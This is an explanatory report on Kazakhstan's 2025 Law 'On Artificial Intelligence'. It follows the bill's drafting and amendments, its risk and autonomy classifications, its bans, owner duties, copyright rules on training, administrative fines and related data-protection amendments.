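# Kazakhstan's 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence and its national AI programme

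## How the bill was drafted and changed in parliament

Kazakhstan's Law No. 230-VIII "On Artificial Intelligence" is the country's first statute devoted to AI. It places duties on those who own or run AI systems, prohibits some kinds of system, and provides a legal basis for a state platform for storing data and training models. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed the law on 17 November 2025 and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *Президент подписал Закон «Об искусственном интеллекте»* (2025).

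At the time, Kazakhstan's parliament had two chambers. Kupbayeva explains in *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law* that the lower house, the Mazhilis, passed bills and sent them to the Senate, which could send them on to the president or return them for reconsideration. In 2026 a single-chamber parliament, the Kurultai, replaced both chambers, so later amendments to the law pass through one house, without the second review this bill had in October 2025.

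The ministry in charge, which the law calls the "authorised body", is the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. It was new when the bill reached the Senate, and its head, Zhaslan Madiyev, had until then run the ministry of digital development. In The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Nears Adoption of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Law*, Yekaterina Smyshlyaeva, the Mazhilis deputy who led the working group on the bill, described the new ministry as the main regulator of AI, with the National Security Committee overseeing cybersecurity.

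### The deputies' bill

Tokayev asked for legislation on the responsible use of AI in a speech on 11 December 2024, and the Institute of Parliamentarism's *Artificial Intelligence in Kazakhstan* traces the bill's priorities to that speech. Members of the Mazhilis formally initiated the bill, which entered that house on 5 February 2025. Smyshlyaeva published an outline of the bill. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* took its headline from the bill's most striking clause.

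Deputies presented the bill in the Mazhilis on 3 March. They said the ban on fully autonomous systems was meant to reduce the risk of unintended consequences where no human oversees the machine, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Introduces AI Regulation Bill to Ensure Human Oversight* (2025). Another deputy, Anas Bakkozhayev, said he feared AI, which he thought would erode traditions and independent thinking, and he suspected chatbots such as ChatGPT of gathering sensitive data. Nikita Shatalov raised leaks of personal data, according to Tengrinews' *AI law*, and Elnur Beisenbaev raised the loss of jobs, according to Tengrinews' *Deputies worried by AI "taking over" Kazakhstan*.

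The working group included industry representatives. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Sets Stage for AI Regulation with New Draft Law* lists the Atameken chamber of entrepreneurs, the telecoms operator Kazakhtelecom, National Information Technologies, two IT associations and Yandex Qazaqstan among the participants, alongside deputies, ministry officials and lawyers.

The most detailed criticism of the early draft came in *Предложения и рекомендации по проектам Законов Республики Казахстан «Об искусственном интеллекте»*, by the Institute of Parliamentarism, a body under the Presidential Administration. The institute's lawyers doubted that AI needed its own statute, since the government was preparing a Digital Code that would cover the whole field. They pointed out that the draft made everyone who creates or operates a system responsible "according to their role" but gave no way to decide whether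 the developer, the operator or the user was responsible for a particular error. They also asked how an "owner" differed from a "possessor", given that the draft assigned both the same rights and duties. They proposed that whoever uses, deploys or distributes a foreign system in Kazakhstan should be responsible for the legality of its results, because a national law is hard to enforce against a developer abroad.

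Parliament adopted few of the institute's proposals. The signed law is a separate statute, still uses "owner" and "possessor" without defining either, lacks the kind of clause on foreign systems that the institute wanted, and leaves the division of responsibility to other laws. The definition of AI did change. The institute had objected to the phrase "information and communication technology" because AI is a collection of methods, and had suggested "a set of technologies". The working group went further and defined AI as a functional ability to imitate human cognition. Smyshlyaeva later told senators that AI no longer fits the notion of a technology and can already exist in biological media, for example. She said the group had therefore applied the rules to AI systems, which existing IT law could accommodate.

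### First reading, 14 May 2025

The Mazhilis approved the bill at first reading on 14 May. The official Kazakh text, Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Жасанды интеллект туралы*, has seven chapters and 28 articles. Astana Hub, the country's start-up hub, summarised the sitting in *Kazakhstan forms the rules of the game for artificial intelligence*, which records the deputies' questions and the replies, some of which match the bill poorly.

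One concern was that strict rules would push research abroad, as critics say has happened in the European Union. The response was that Kazakhstan would regulate only high-risk systems and leave the rest flexible. Yet Article 15 of the bill obliged the owners and possessors of every AI system to manage its risks, keep it secure and support its users. Only the paperwork varied with the system's impact. Deputies feared that concentrating so much information on one state platform could lead to data leaks. They were told that the platform would give access only to anonymised datasets, but the bill contained no such limit. It left the matter to data-management requirements that the government would approve separately.

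Deputies asked about applying the Criminal Code to deepfakes and were told that labelling and administrative liability would come first, while work on criminal provisions continued. Smyshlyaeva said afterwards, in Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan moves to fine creators of deepfakes under new AI legislation*, that fines would initially fall on the owners of the services and that caution was needed with the Criminal Code. Deputies also asked about students' use of ChatGPT, which the sponsors said was outside the bill's scope.

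Deputies asked who owns a work created by AI. They were told that the rights belong to the system's owner, but that the topic needed more study. Article 23 of the bill did not support this answer, since it only referred to existing copyright law. By September the Mazhilis had adopted a different rule.

Lawyers at GRATA International, writing in Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*, thought most of the provisions were declaratory. They also saw a practical problem with the list of bans, which drew heavily on the EU's AI Act. Many systems already running in Kazakhstan partly performed some of the prohibited functions, and the bill gave no criteria for deciding which systems would have to stop.

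### What the Mazhilis rewrote by September

The Mazhilis held the second reading on 24 September and hearings on AI two days later. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Enacts AI Law, Parliament Weighs Opportunities and Risks* described the vote as enactment, almost two months before the bill became law. The text that went to the Senate, the Mazhilis' *Об искусственном интеллекте*, had 31 articles in six chapters. The table compares it with the May bill and the signed statute, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

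| Point | Bill at first reading, May | Mazhilis text, September | Signed law, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems outside human control | Ban on creating them or putting them into circulation | No ban; other laws set the terms for "high autonomy" systems | As in September |
| Real-time remote biometric identification in public places | Ban, except where a law allows it | No specific ban | No specific ban |
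| Untargeted collection of face images for recognition databases | Ban | General ban on handling personal data in breach of data law | As in September |
| Right to information about automated decisions | Every individual whom the decision concerns | The user whom the decision concerns | As in September |
| Copyright in AI-assisted works | Reference to copyright law | No protection without a human creative contribution | Protection only with a human creative contribution |
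| Duty when a risk of a prohibited use appears | Measures to minimise damage | Immediate measures to minimise damage | Immediate measures to prevent and minimise damage |
| Liability insurance | Voluntary | Voluntary | In accordance with other laws |

The bans on autonomous systems and on biometric identification were in Smyshlyaeva's February outline and survived the first reading. They were dropped over the summer while the bill was in the Mazhilis, and the Senate had no part in removing them.

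In October, Smyshlyaeva came close to explaining why the group had dropped the earlier ban on highly autonomous systems. Senator Sovetbek Medebayev had asked who is responsible when an autonomous machine causes an incident, and mentioned a Yandex robot that had blocked a government motorcade. She replied that highly autonomous systems were not yet widespread in Kazakhstan and that separate statutes would govern them, because the right rules depend on the industry. Driverless vehicles, for example, would need their own law. This is an argument for regulating such systems case by case, though she did not mention the ban or say why the group had dropped it. Her answer implies that no highly autonomous system may run until a statute covers it, but the text only leaves the "specifics" of such systems to other laws and does not expressly prohibit them in the meantime.

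The definition of a fully autonomous system also changed. In May, it meant a system that makes decisions regardless of preset parameters and is outside its owner's control. Since September, it has meant a system whose decisions a person cannot correct or cancel.

No comparable explanation exists for the changes to the two biometric clauses. In the Senate, the rapporteur read out the remaining bans one by one, but no senator asked about the missing ones and nobody gave a reason for removing them. The May ban on real-time identification already allowed exceptions, but a police force or shopping centre that wanted to identify passers-by would have needed a law permitting it. The signed AI law contains no specific obstacle, so an opponent has to find one in the rules on personal data or discrimination. The clause that replaced the one on face images is similarly weak because it prohibits only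 what data-protection law already forbids. Press accounts obscured this. Prilepskaya, in *Senate Returns AI Legislation to Majilis with 13 Amendments*, listed the collection of biometric data without consent among the things the law prohibits, but the law has no ban in those words.

The narrowing from "every individual" to "user" is easy to miss and may affect more people. When a bank scores loan applicants with an AI model, the bank uses the system, and the applicant may never interact with it. The May text gave the applicant a clear right to learn how the automated processing works, what might follow from it and how to object. Now the applicant must first count as a "user". In the same revision, the Mazhilis also removed the reference to people who use a system's results from the definition of "user", leaving only those who use the system itself.

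The Institute of Parliamentarism had criticised this clause, arguing that nobody can predict every consequence of a self-learning model and that a right to object is empty without a procedure, deadlines and a way to reverse wrong decisions. It asked parliament to add all three. The Mazhilis text omits the word "possible" before "consequences", possibly in response to the point about prediction, but adds no procedure. Neither the institute's comments nor the Senate debate contains an argument for limiting the right to users.

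Users gained some protections and lost others. They gained the right to an explanation of results that affect them and the right to refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law requires them to. The May bill had obliged owners to tell users how a system works and which of their data it uses. The September text replaced that duty with an opportunity to read the user agreement beforehand, and it lets users ask about the data behind a decision only as far as the agreement allows. Because owners write the agreements, they have considerable influence over how much they must disclose.

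The Mazhilis tightened other parts of the bill. The May version required owners to warn users about synthetic results that might mislead them. By September, the bill prohibited anyone from distributing any synthetic results without a machine-readable mark and a visible or otherwise perceptible warning. Deputies removed the word "significantly" from the ban on manipulative techniques that distort behaviour. The list of bans now covered operating a prohibited system, rather than creating it and putting it into circulation. Owners also had to update their risk assessments at least once a year. Deputies added articles on audits, lists of trusted high-risk systems and access to the state platform's computing resources.

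The bill's copyright provisions grew from a single sentence to five paragraphs. Defending the new rules before the Senate, Smyshlyaeva said that copyright everywhere belongs to human beings. She wanted to protect prompts, the instructions a person gives an AI system, because the prompts for a three-minute film can run to 100 or 200 pages and contain all the directing and script decisions. She conceded that a one-line request for a clip about autumn has no such value. On training, she compared a model that learns from works of art to a person who does the same. She said authors who object could post a machine-readable prohibition, since no human could check the millions of items used to train a model. Senator Asem Rakhmetova had asked how authors would be paid. Vice-minister Dmitry Mun called a licensing platform a good idea for the future, and the law provides no compensation scheme.

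### The Senate's amendments

The Senate considered three linked laws on 23 October 2025: the AI law, a companion law amending other statutes, and changes to the code of administrative offences. The Senate's verbatim record, *Қазақстан Республикасы Парламенті Сенатының отырысы* (2025), lists six amendments to the AI law, three to the companion law and seven to the code, a total of 16. Press reports gave 13, which may leave out the three to the companion law, but this is a guess.

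Senators pressed the ministry on liability at the sitting. Serik Shaidarov asked how it would stop deepfakes, and Mun talked mostly about fraudulent phone calls and the import of SIM cards until the chairman, Maulen Ashimbayev, interrupted to say that the question was much broader. Smyshlyaeva then said there were no criminal penalties because changes to the Criminal Code require a separate bill and because the tools for detecting deepfakes were still too unreliable to work without a complaint from the person depicted. Zakirzhan Kuziyev worried that the AI would produce wrong decisions if state agencies published conflicting statistics and then fed them into the platform's data libraries. Mun replied that agency heads are personally responsible for the data they hand over and must sign monthly statements that it is correct.

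The Senate's amendments were modest. Bibigul Akkozhina, who presented the laws for the lead committee, explained that the Mazhilis text required owners only to minimise damage once they had identified a risk, and that the Senate wanted them to prevent it too. The Senate also added a fuller reference to people's rights and freedoms. The word "immediate" was already in the Mazhilis text, although Kupbayeva credits the Senate with the duty to take "immediate" preventive measures. As a result of the Senate's changes, an owner who finds that a system could manipulate its users must act to stop that happening, even if nobody has yet been harmed.

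The copyright amendment changed the wording more than the rule. The Mazhilis version denied protection to works that AI systems create without a human creative contribution. The signed law protects works created "using" AI systems only if a human made a creative contribution. Both versions exclude nearly the same works, but the signed one more clearly applies to works where AI was one tool among several. Smyshlyaeva had told senators, about the earlier wording, that anyone who claims a creative contribution will have to prove it.

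On 29 October the Mazhilis accepted all the Senate's changes and sent the law to Tokayev. Kupbayeva, reporting on the vote, wrote that the Senate's proposals included mandatory liability insurance for harm caused by AI. Akkozhina had encouraged this reading by speaking of applying compulsory insurance alongside voluntary, but she also said "in accordance with the laws". That qualification matters because Article 24, as published, drops the words "on a voluntary basis" and refers to other laws. The article itself does not specify who must buy cover, set a minimum sum or single out a class of system.

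Mun told the Senate of Kazakhstan that compulsory insurance for medium-risk systems would be premature because the ministry first had to study the market. He said the ministry was working on a further version of the law that might require insurance for high-risk systems. At the same sitting, the senator Ali Bektayev complained that voluntary insurance leaves the injured party unprotected and that no standard terms exist for such policies. The amendment removes a phrase that would have contradicted a later statute on compulsory insurance, but it solves neither problem. Until parliament passes such a statute, Article 24 does not require owners of AI systems to insure them.

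## What the signed law requires

Kazakhstan's AI law, published in November 2025, opens with definitions and principles, including fairness, explainability and safety. Articles 15 to 23 contain most of the day-to-day rules for owners of AI systems. Which companies those rules bind depends on a few terms defined in Article 1 and on two terms it does not define.

### Who and what the law covers

Article 1(3) defines AI as the ability to imitate human cognition and produce results that match or exceed those of human intellectual work. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes this definition as broad but useful for telling AI apart from other software. The definition has less effect on the law's scope than it appears to, because Article 1(5) defines an AI system as an IT object that runs on one or more AI models. Scope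 therefore depends on what counts as a model. Article 1(8) describes a model as a software product for specialised tasks that can adapt, learn from accumulated experience and optimise its own results. This wording fits current products badly, since a general-purpose chatbot has no specialised task and many models keep fixed parameters once in service, so they do not learn from their users. The ministry can settle such doubts under Article 13(1)(6), which lets it approve criteria for what counts as an AI system.

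Article 1(7) defines a user as a person who uses an AI system for a specific function or task. The law does not define "owner" or "possessor", but the Russian text that the Mazhilis sent to the Senate uses *sobstvennik* and *vladelets*, ordinary property-law words for someone who owns a thing and someone who lawfully holds it. Article 38 of the Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan (2026), a general statute on digital systems, supports this reading because it gives owners and holders of digital objects either ownership or other rights under a law or contract. A company that runs a system under licence is therefore probably a possessor.

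A bank that builds a loan-scoring program on a foreign company's model owns or possesses an AI system. A clerk at the bank who drafts letters in a chatbot is a user. The foreign company is harder to classify because, as Khamidullina and Greshnikov point out, the law does not define developers, distributors or integrators. The law also lacks the EU's distinction between personal and professional use. GRATA's lawyers, writing in Legal 500, criticised the same omission in the May 2025 draft. As written, the law requires a student who runs a model on a laptop to manage its risks and keep documentation.

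Some of this wording has since changed. A statute of 24 June 2026 amends five provisions of the law, including the definition of an AI system and the paragraph on risk levels, with effect sixty days after publication, according to official notes in the law's Kazakh text. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that most of the same statute's personal-data provisions take effect on 25 August. The five amended provisions all used the older terms "informatization" and information systems, while the Digital Code uses digital objects and digital systems, so the amendments may do little more than update the terms.

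### Risk and autonomy

Article 17(1) sorts AI systems into three risk levels by the effects of a breakdown or stoppage. Users barely notice when a minimal-risk system breaks down or stops. If a medium-risk system does, their work becomes less efficient and someone may suffer material damage or moral harm, the civil-law term for distress and similar injuries. If a high-risk system does, the result may be an emergency or significant harm to defence, security, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives. The owner or possessor assigns the level under general rules for classifying IT objects, and the AI law does not require an official to confirm the choice.

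Rating risk by the effects of a disruption works for a system that balances a power grid, where the main danger is an outage, but it works poorly for hiring. An employer's model for ranking job applicants might have learned from past decisions to mark down women who took maternity leave. If the model breaks down, recruiters read the applications themselves and hiring slows, which points to medium risk at most. Article 17(1) does not count the harm to these women, because it occurs while the model runs as designed. Similarly, a bank might rate a credit model high-risk because an outage would freeze lending, but the rating would not take into account unfair refusals of sound borrowers from poor districts. The Russian word for disruption, *narushenie*, can also cover a malfunction, so an owner might have to count errors caused by a fault. Bias that a model has learned correctly from biased records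 is not a fault in this sense.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies systems by their purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and the assessment of people's creditworthiness. A provider can exempt a listed system by showing that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people, as a program that ranks applicants does. According to GRATA's lawyers in Legal 500, the Act requires an assessment before a high-risk system reaches the market, monitoring afterwards, and records of where the data came from and how the developer cleaned and labelled it. Kazakhstan's law requires no check before a system goes on the market, at any risk level. A later EU regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Uredba Evropskega parlamenta in Sveta o spremembi uredb (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), aims to simplify the AI Act's implementation.

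Kazakhstan's law still applies to the biased hiring model. Article 6 prohibits discrimination by any AI system. Article 18 requires every owner to analyse the risks of a system in its intended use, which is where this bias would show up. Article 15 bases the required documentation on a system's effect on people's rights as well as on security, so the ministry could demand fuller records for hiring tools than their risk level suggests. According to EY, the new administrative offence of failing to manage risks covers only high-risk systems, so an owner who rates its own system as medium-risk still has the duty but cannot be fined under that provision.

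Article 17(2) separately classifies AI systems by autonomy. A low-autonomy system makes recommendations, and a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system makes decisions that a person can correct or cancel. A high-autonomy system makes decisions that nobody can correct or cancel, and such systems are left to other laws. The difference between low and medium autonomy has no legal consequence in the AI law.

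The boundaries between autonomy levels are not firm. A system that ranks job applications counts as low-autonomy even if the recruiter accepts every ranking without opening an application, because the recruiter still makes the final choice. The highest level depends on whether a person can reverse the system's decisions, even trivial ones, so a trading program whose orders execute in microseconds could qualify. Article 8(1) requires owners, possessors and users to keep continuous control over every system, according to their roles. An owner could reconcile this with high autonomy by keeping the power to switch the system off, since the definition of high autonomy concerns individual decisions.

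Article 17(4) also divides systems into open, closed and local. Anyone may use and modify the architecture and parameters of an open system under the user agreement, while the owner of a closed system restricts access to them. Local systems train and run on the owner's infrastructure without a connection to public networks. The categories overlap, because a hospital can run an open model on an isolated server. They matter mainly for data to which the law restricts access. Article 17(4) assigns such data to local systems, but also allows open systems to process it if they comply with the legislation on informatization. It has no matching sentence for closed systems, which include most commercial chatbots, so it does not make clear whether a hospital may send patient records to one.

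### The seven bans

Article 17(3) prohibits anyone in Kazakhstan from creating or operating a system with any of seven capabilities.

| Banned capability | What limits the ban |
|---|---|
| 1. Subconscious, manipulative or other methods that distort a person's behaviour | They must also limit informed choice or force potentially harmful decisions |
| 2. Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, social status or other circumstances | The purpose must be to cause or threaten harm |
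| 3. Assessing and classifying people over time by social behaviour or personal characteristics | Other laws may allow it |
| 4. Collecting and processing personal data unlawfully | Data-protection law decides what is unlawful |
| 5. Classifying people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or other traits | The purpose must be discrimination |
| 6. Detecting a person's emotions | The person may consent, and other laws may allow it |
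| 7. Creating and distributing prohibited AI results | Other laws decide what is prohibited |

Article 17(3) prohibits systems that have certain capabilities, whether or not anyone uses those capabilities. Lawyers usually present it as a list of prohibited uses, as Batakliev (2026) does in *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*, and Unicase's *Kazakhstan’s First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January 2026* has a heading on prohibited practices. Almost any chatbot can judge from an email whether the writer is angry, and a determined user can often get one to produce illegal text, so bans 6 and 7, read literally, would outlaw general-purpose models. A regulator could avoid that result by looking at what the owner built the system to do, but Article 17(3) does not mention the owner's purpose.

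Ban 3 is aimed at social scoring but is broad. It covers companies as well as the state, and it applies even if the scoring harms no one. A lender that tracks repayments for years assesses people over time by known and predicted characteristics, so it needs a law that permits this. An employer that ranks applicants by predicted performance may need one too. The employer's model could therefore be medium-risk under one paragraph of Article 17 and illegal under another.

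Only parliament can create the exceptions to bans 3 and 6, because the exceptions require a "law". Article 2 uses the broader term "legislation" for a body of rules that includes government and ministry acts. Khamidullina and Greshnikov use the broader term when they paraphrase the exceptions, but under the law's wording a ministerial order would not be enough.

Kazakhstan's law prohibits emotion recognition in all settings unless the person consents, whereas the EU prohibits it in workplaces and education, with narrow exceptions. An employer in Almaty can therefore ask its staff to agree to software that infers their emotions from their faces, and staff who worry about their jobs may well agree.

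### Duties of owners and possessors

The most demanding duty is risk management. Under Article 18(1), the owner or possessor must:

- identify and analyse known and foreseeable risks in the system's intended use;
- assess the risks both in that use and in foreseeable misuse;
- take targeted measures to prevent and remove them;
- update this work at least once a year, for as long as the system exists.

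Article 18(2) requires immediate action when a banned capability may arise, which can include suspending or shutting down the system. Unicase says the shutdown duty applies to any threat to people's rights, but Article 18(2) refers only to the bans.

Article 15 requires owners to protect a system against failures and unauthorised access. High-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure, or that generate state information resources, must meet the security requirements for state systems. Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan* quotes a ministry statement that emphasised this rule when the law took effect. Owners must also maintain the documents specified in a ministry-approved list. Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect high-risk systems to need full technical files and audit logs, and note that owners do not have to disclose source code. Owners must also support users and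 let them read the user agreement before they start using the system.

Two general provisions go much further. Article 11(1) requires safety standards that exclude the possibility of unforeseen consequences or abuse, which no developer can guarantee. Article 21(5) makes owners and possessors responsible for ensuring that a system's results comply with Kazakhstan's legislation. It has no exception for cases where a user deliberately extracts illegal content, so as written, it makes a chatbot's owner responsible for that content too.

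Article 21(1) requires that users know when goods, works or services involve AI, but it does not specify who must tell them. The word "user" is also awkward, because someone who buys a chair designed by an AI system has not used that system. Consumer law partly fills the gap. Khamidullina and Greshnikov report that sellers and manufacturers must now inform consumers about the risks and safe use of goods with AI components, in the accompanying documents, on the packaging or by other customary means.

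Article 21(2) is stricter and bans distributing synthetic results without a mark and a warning. Article 1(4) defines synthetic results as images, video, audio or text that an AI system has made or altered and that imitate a person's appearance, voice or behaviour, or events that did not happen. This definition is narrower than Unicase's reading, which applies the duty to any content that AI creates or modifies. An AI-written summary of a tax form, for example, is not covered because it imitates neither a person nor an invented event. The definition does include an AI-written short story, since fiction consists of events that did not happen. It has no exception for art or satire, whereas the EU's AI Act has a lighter disclosure duty for works that are evidently artistic or satirical.

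Under Article 21(3), the owner or possessor of an AI system is responsible for informing users about synthetic results. A person who removes the label from a deepfake and reposts it breaks the rule on distribution, but the company whose system made the video still has the duty to inform users.

### What users can ask for

Besides the rights to an explanation and to refuse to deal with an AI system, Article 16 entitles users to have their data protected and to defend their intellectual property in what they make with AI. Users can learn about the data behind a decision only as far as confidentiality, trade secrets and the user agreement allow. They must also stay within their access rights and follow safety rules.

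Article 16 contains no right to demand that owners correct AI decisions, although EY lists one. Article 7(2) entitles users only to information about the processing and about how to object. Article 43 of the Digital Code comes closer to what EY describes. It allows anyone subject to a fully automated decision, user or not, to learn the main factors behind it and to request a review by a specialist, in the cases and manner that other legislation prescribes. For example, a rejected job applicant would benefit only if no recruiter took part in the decision.

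### Audits and the trusted lists

Article 20 describes an audit but does not require anyone to undergo one. The auditor follows the general rules for information systems. EY identifies these as a June 2018 ministerial order under which private auditors do the work. For an AI system, the auditor must also check the quality and legality of the data libraries used in training and look for banned capabilities.

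Under Article 19, government agencies compile lists of trusted high-risk systems for their own sectors, and an owner who wants a place on a list must have the system audited. Batakliev stresses that participation is voluntary. Khamidullina and Greshnikov write that the law makes an audit mandatory for high-risk systems classed as critical infrastructure, but the AI law has no such clause. They may be relying on information-security rules, since Article 33 of the Digital Code requires owners of critical digital objects to conduct a cybersecurity audit where other laws provide for it. A cybersecurity audit tests a system's defences and need not examine its training data.

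Owners have little reason to apply for a listing, because Article 19 attaches no advantage to it beyond publicity. The Digital Code's procurement rule for state bodies concerns a separate register of trusted digital objects. Owners of medium-risk systems cannot apply, so an employer could not use the list to show that its hiring model had passed an audit.

### Copyright

Article 23(1) requires a human creative contribution for copyright protection. In GRATA International's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, the lawyer Timur Berekmoinov concludes that the law therefore treats AI as a tool, which leaves courts to examine what the human author did. He expects them to look at editing, composition, narrative structure and stylistic choices. How much contribution is enough remains open, and Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law* leaves the threshold to future judges or legislators. Someone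 who types one line and keeps the first picture probably has no copyright in it, but the case is harder if they generate 200 pictures and carefully select one.

Article 23(2) protects prompts that result from a person's intellectual creative activity, but this does not automatically protect the output. A screenwriter may own a hundred-page prompt and still have to prove that they contributed creatively to the film an AI system made from it. The prompt would be the obvious evidence, but Article 23 does not specify whether it is sufficient.

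The provisions on training are the most difficult in the law:

- Paragraph 3 excludes training from the free use of works for education or science.
- Paragraph 4 provides that training does not involve using a work in the ways reserved to its author, such as reproduction, distribution and adaptation.
- Paragraph 5 permits training only if the author or rights holder has not prohibited it in machine-readable form.

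Developers need an exception such as free use only for acts that would otherwise infringe copyright. Paragraph 4 provides that training uses none of the author's rights. If so, developers don't need the exception that paragraph 3 withholds, and paragraph 5 lets authors veto something that copyright does not otherwise let them control.

Wolters Kluwer resolves this by treating training as a separate category of use. On this view, the veto resembles a new exclusive right that neither the Civil Code nor the Copyright Law yet recognises, and paragraph 3 stops developers from using the education and science exceptions to get around it. Batakliev agrees. EY concludes more simply that training is lawful unless the rights holder has opted out, and that it does not violate exclusive rights. This leaves open what a developer violates by ignoring an opt-out.

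The Russian text also allows a reading more favourable to authors. Its verb in paragraph 4, *ne predpolagayet*, can mean that permission to train does not include permission to reproduce or distribute. Reproducing whole chapters of a novel in a model's output would then infringe copyright, even if the training was lawful. But developers normally have to copy works to train on them, so a strict ban on reproduction would cancel the permission in paragraph 5.

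What an author can do when a developer ignores a valid prohibition depends on which reading is correct. If the veto is an exclusive right, the author can sue for copyright infringement. If paragraph 4 means that training never involves exclusive rights, the developer has broken the AI law but has not infringed copyright, and the author needs another basis for a claim.

Authors also need a format that developers' software can recognise. Article 22(3) leaves the procedure for machine-readable prohibitions to the ministry. Wolters Kluwer found no working mechanism for such prohibitions when the law was adopted, and in March 2026 Batakliev still described practical mechanisms as lacking. Without a common format, the rule favours developers, because paragraph 5 treats an author's silence as permission. A novelist whose book circulates only in print, or in scans posted by other people, has no obvious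 place to put a prohibition.

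## Enforcement, liability and the rules added since

The AI law contains no penalties, and Article 30 leaves them to other laws. Tokayev signed Law No. 232-VIII on the same day as the AI law. According to the Senate of Kazakhstan, it amends the Code of Administrative Offences. The code now has an Article 641-1 on violations of AI legislation.

### Offences and fines

Article 641-1 contains two offences. According to EY, one is an owner's or possessor's failure to inform users about synthetic results that may mislead them. The other is a failure to manage the risks of a high-risk system, if that failure damages health or well-being, produces or spreads prohibited or false information, leads to discrimination or causes other harm. Ulitin's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes both offences more broadly. Under that description, users could also face fines,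 and any harmful use of AI might be an offence. EY's version fits the AI law better, because the law makes owners and possessors responsible for informing users and managing risks.

The fines depend on the type of offender. Ulitin gives them in monthly calculation indices, each worth 4,325 tenge in 2026. According to EY, the higher rate applies to a repeat offence within a year.

| Offender | First violation | Repeat violation |
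|---|---|---|
| Individual | 15 indices (64,875 tenge) | 30 indices (129,750 tenge) |
| Small business or non-profit | 20 indices (86,500 tenge) | 50 indices (216,250 tenge) |
| Medium-sized business | 30 indices (129,750 tenge) | 70 indices (302,750 tenge) |
| Large business | 100 indices (432,500 tenge) | 200 indices (865,000 tenge) |

The highest fine is about $1,900 at the exchange rate of early December 2026. Fines for a first violation range from 15 to 100 indices, the same as in the proposal for owners of deepfake services that Smyshlyaeva described to Tengrinews in May 2025. She put these fines at 58,000 to 393,000 tenge, using the 2025 value of the index. The adopted article also covers failures to manage risk and at least doubles the fine for repeat violations.

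Going by EY's wording, much of the AI law carries no fine. The owner of a high-risk system who never assesses its risks commits no offence under Article 641-1 until someone suffers harm. The article does not cover someone who reposts a deepfake without its label, because that person does not own the system. There is also no separate fine for building a system with one of the seven banned capabilities, keeping no documentation, or training a model on a novel whose author has opted out. Data-protection law may fill part of this gap. Khamidullina and Greshnikov, lawyers at the Kazakh firm Aequitas, note that courts frequently hold companies liable for personal-data violations, but that case law on AI is undeveloped.

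A paper written in June 2026, five months after the law took effect, cites no fine, inspection or court case under it. No later example is known either, though administrative fines of this size could easily go unreported.

### The companion amendments

The companion law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), covers subjects from postal services to digital assets. Its most important AI provisions amend the laws on consumer rights and personal data.

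The new duty to inform consumers about the risks and safe use of goods with AI components also covers services, and it protects consumers whether or not they count as "users" under the AI law. It does not amount to a duty to explain how the system works. A similar amendment to the media law allows outlets to distribute AI-made material only with the notices that the AI law requires.

The changes to the personal data law partly restore the two biometric bans that the Mazhilis dropped from the AI bill. Article 7(11) of that law now prohibits anyone from creating or expanding a database by untargeted extraction of personal data from publicly available sources. The ban covers names and phone numbers as well as faces. An AI system that builds a database this way would also break the AI law, which outlaws systems that collect personal data unlawfully.

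The amendment does not define "untargeted". A developer who copies millions of web pages to train a language model inevitably gathers personal details too. The wording does not clearly protect a developer who argues that the aim was to collect text and that the result is not a database of people. Another obstacle, according to Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026), is that since 25 August 2026 people who publish their own data do not automatically consent to others collecting or processing it.

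Article 7(12) allows biometric identification in public places without a person's consent only to protect the constitutional order, public order, human rights and freedoms, public health or morals. The police can cite public order, which covers most of what they would want cameras for, but a shopping centre that wants to recognise returning customers for marketing needs their consent. The restriction is therefore serious for companies, but for the state it is much weaker than the original ban.

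The new Article 19-1 prohibits automated processing that creates, changes or ends a person's rights and legitimate interests, unless the person consents or a law allows it. The organisation must explain the procedure and its possible consequences, and let the person object. It has three working days to consider an objection and report the outcome, which the person can appeal. The companion law defines automated processing as processing by an IT object without the participation of the data's owner, its operator or a third party. Processing might therefore fall outside Article 19-1 if an employee approves each result, even as a formality. Morgan Lewis reports that a new definition was due in August 2026, and it may change what the article covers.

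The rules on consent are less generous than official summaries suggest. *Kazakhstan tightens rules on digital assets and data protection* (Usmanova, 2025) reports the presidential office's account that people can withdraw consent at any time. The organisation then has fifteen working days to stop processing, but it may keep data that legislation requires it to hold, or send a reasoned refusal. The companion law requires the state AI platform's operator to remove identifying details from personal data, unless the organisation providing the data has already done so. Deputies had asked about this safeguard in May 2025.

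### The ministry's implementing rules

The AI law leaves four rules on AI systems to the ministry:

- the list of documents that owners and possessors must keep;
- the criteria for deciding which IT objects count as AI systems;
- the procedure for machine-readable forms, which affects both labels on synthetic results and authors' prohibitions on training;
- the procedure for publishing lists of trusted high-risk systems.

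It is unclear whether any of the four was in force by early December 2026. Legal commentary suggests that at least some were late. In June, Khamidullina and Greshnikov were still arguing that the documentation should be proportionate to a system's impact, and they advised companies to write their own "technical passports" describing each system's architecture. If an official list had been available, they would more likely have told clients to follow it.

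The duties took effect whether or not these rules were in place. Since January 2026, the owner of a video generator has had to ensure that its deepfakes carry a machine-readable mark, even without an official format. Owners can still choose a risk level and commission an audit, because the law relies on general IT rules for both. But an audit is of limited use to an owner seeking a place on a trusted list if the relevant agency has no procedure for publishing the list.

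### A refused loan

Khamidullina and Greshnikov illustrate the liability rules with a bank whose AI system refuses a loan because of incorrect or discriminatory data. A bank in Almaty, for example, might license its scoring model from a foreign supplier without knowing that the model gives lower scores to people from one poor district.

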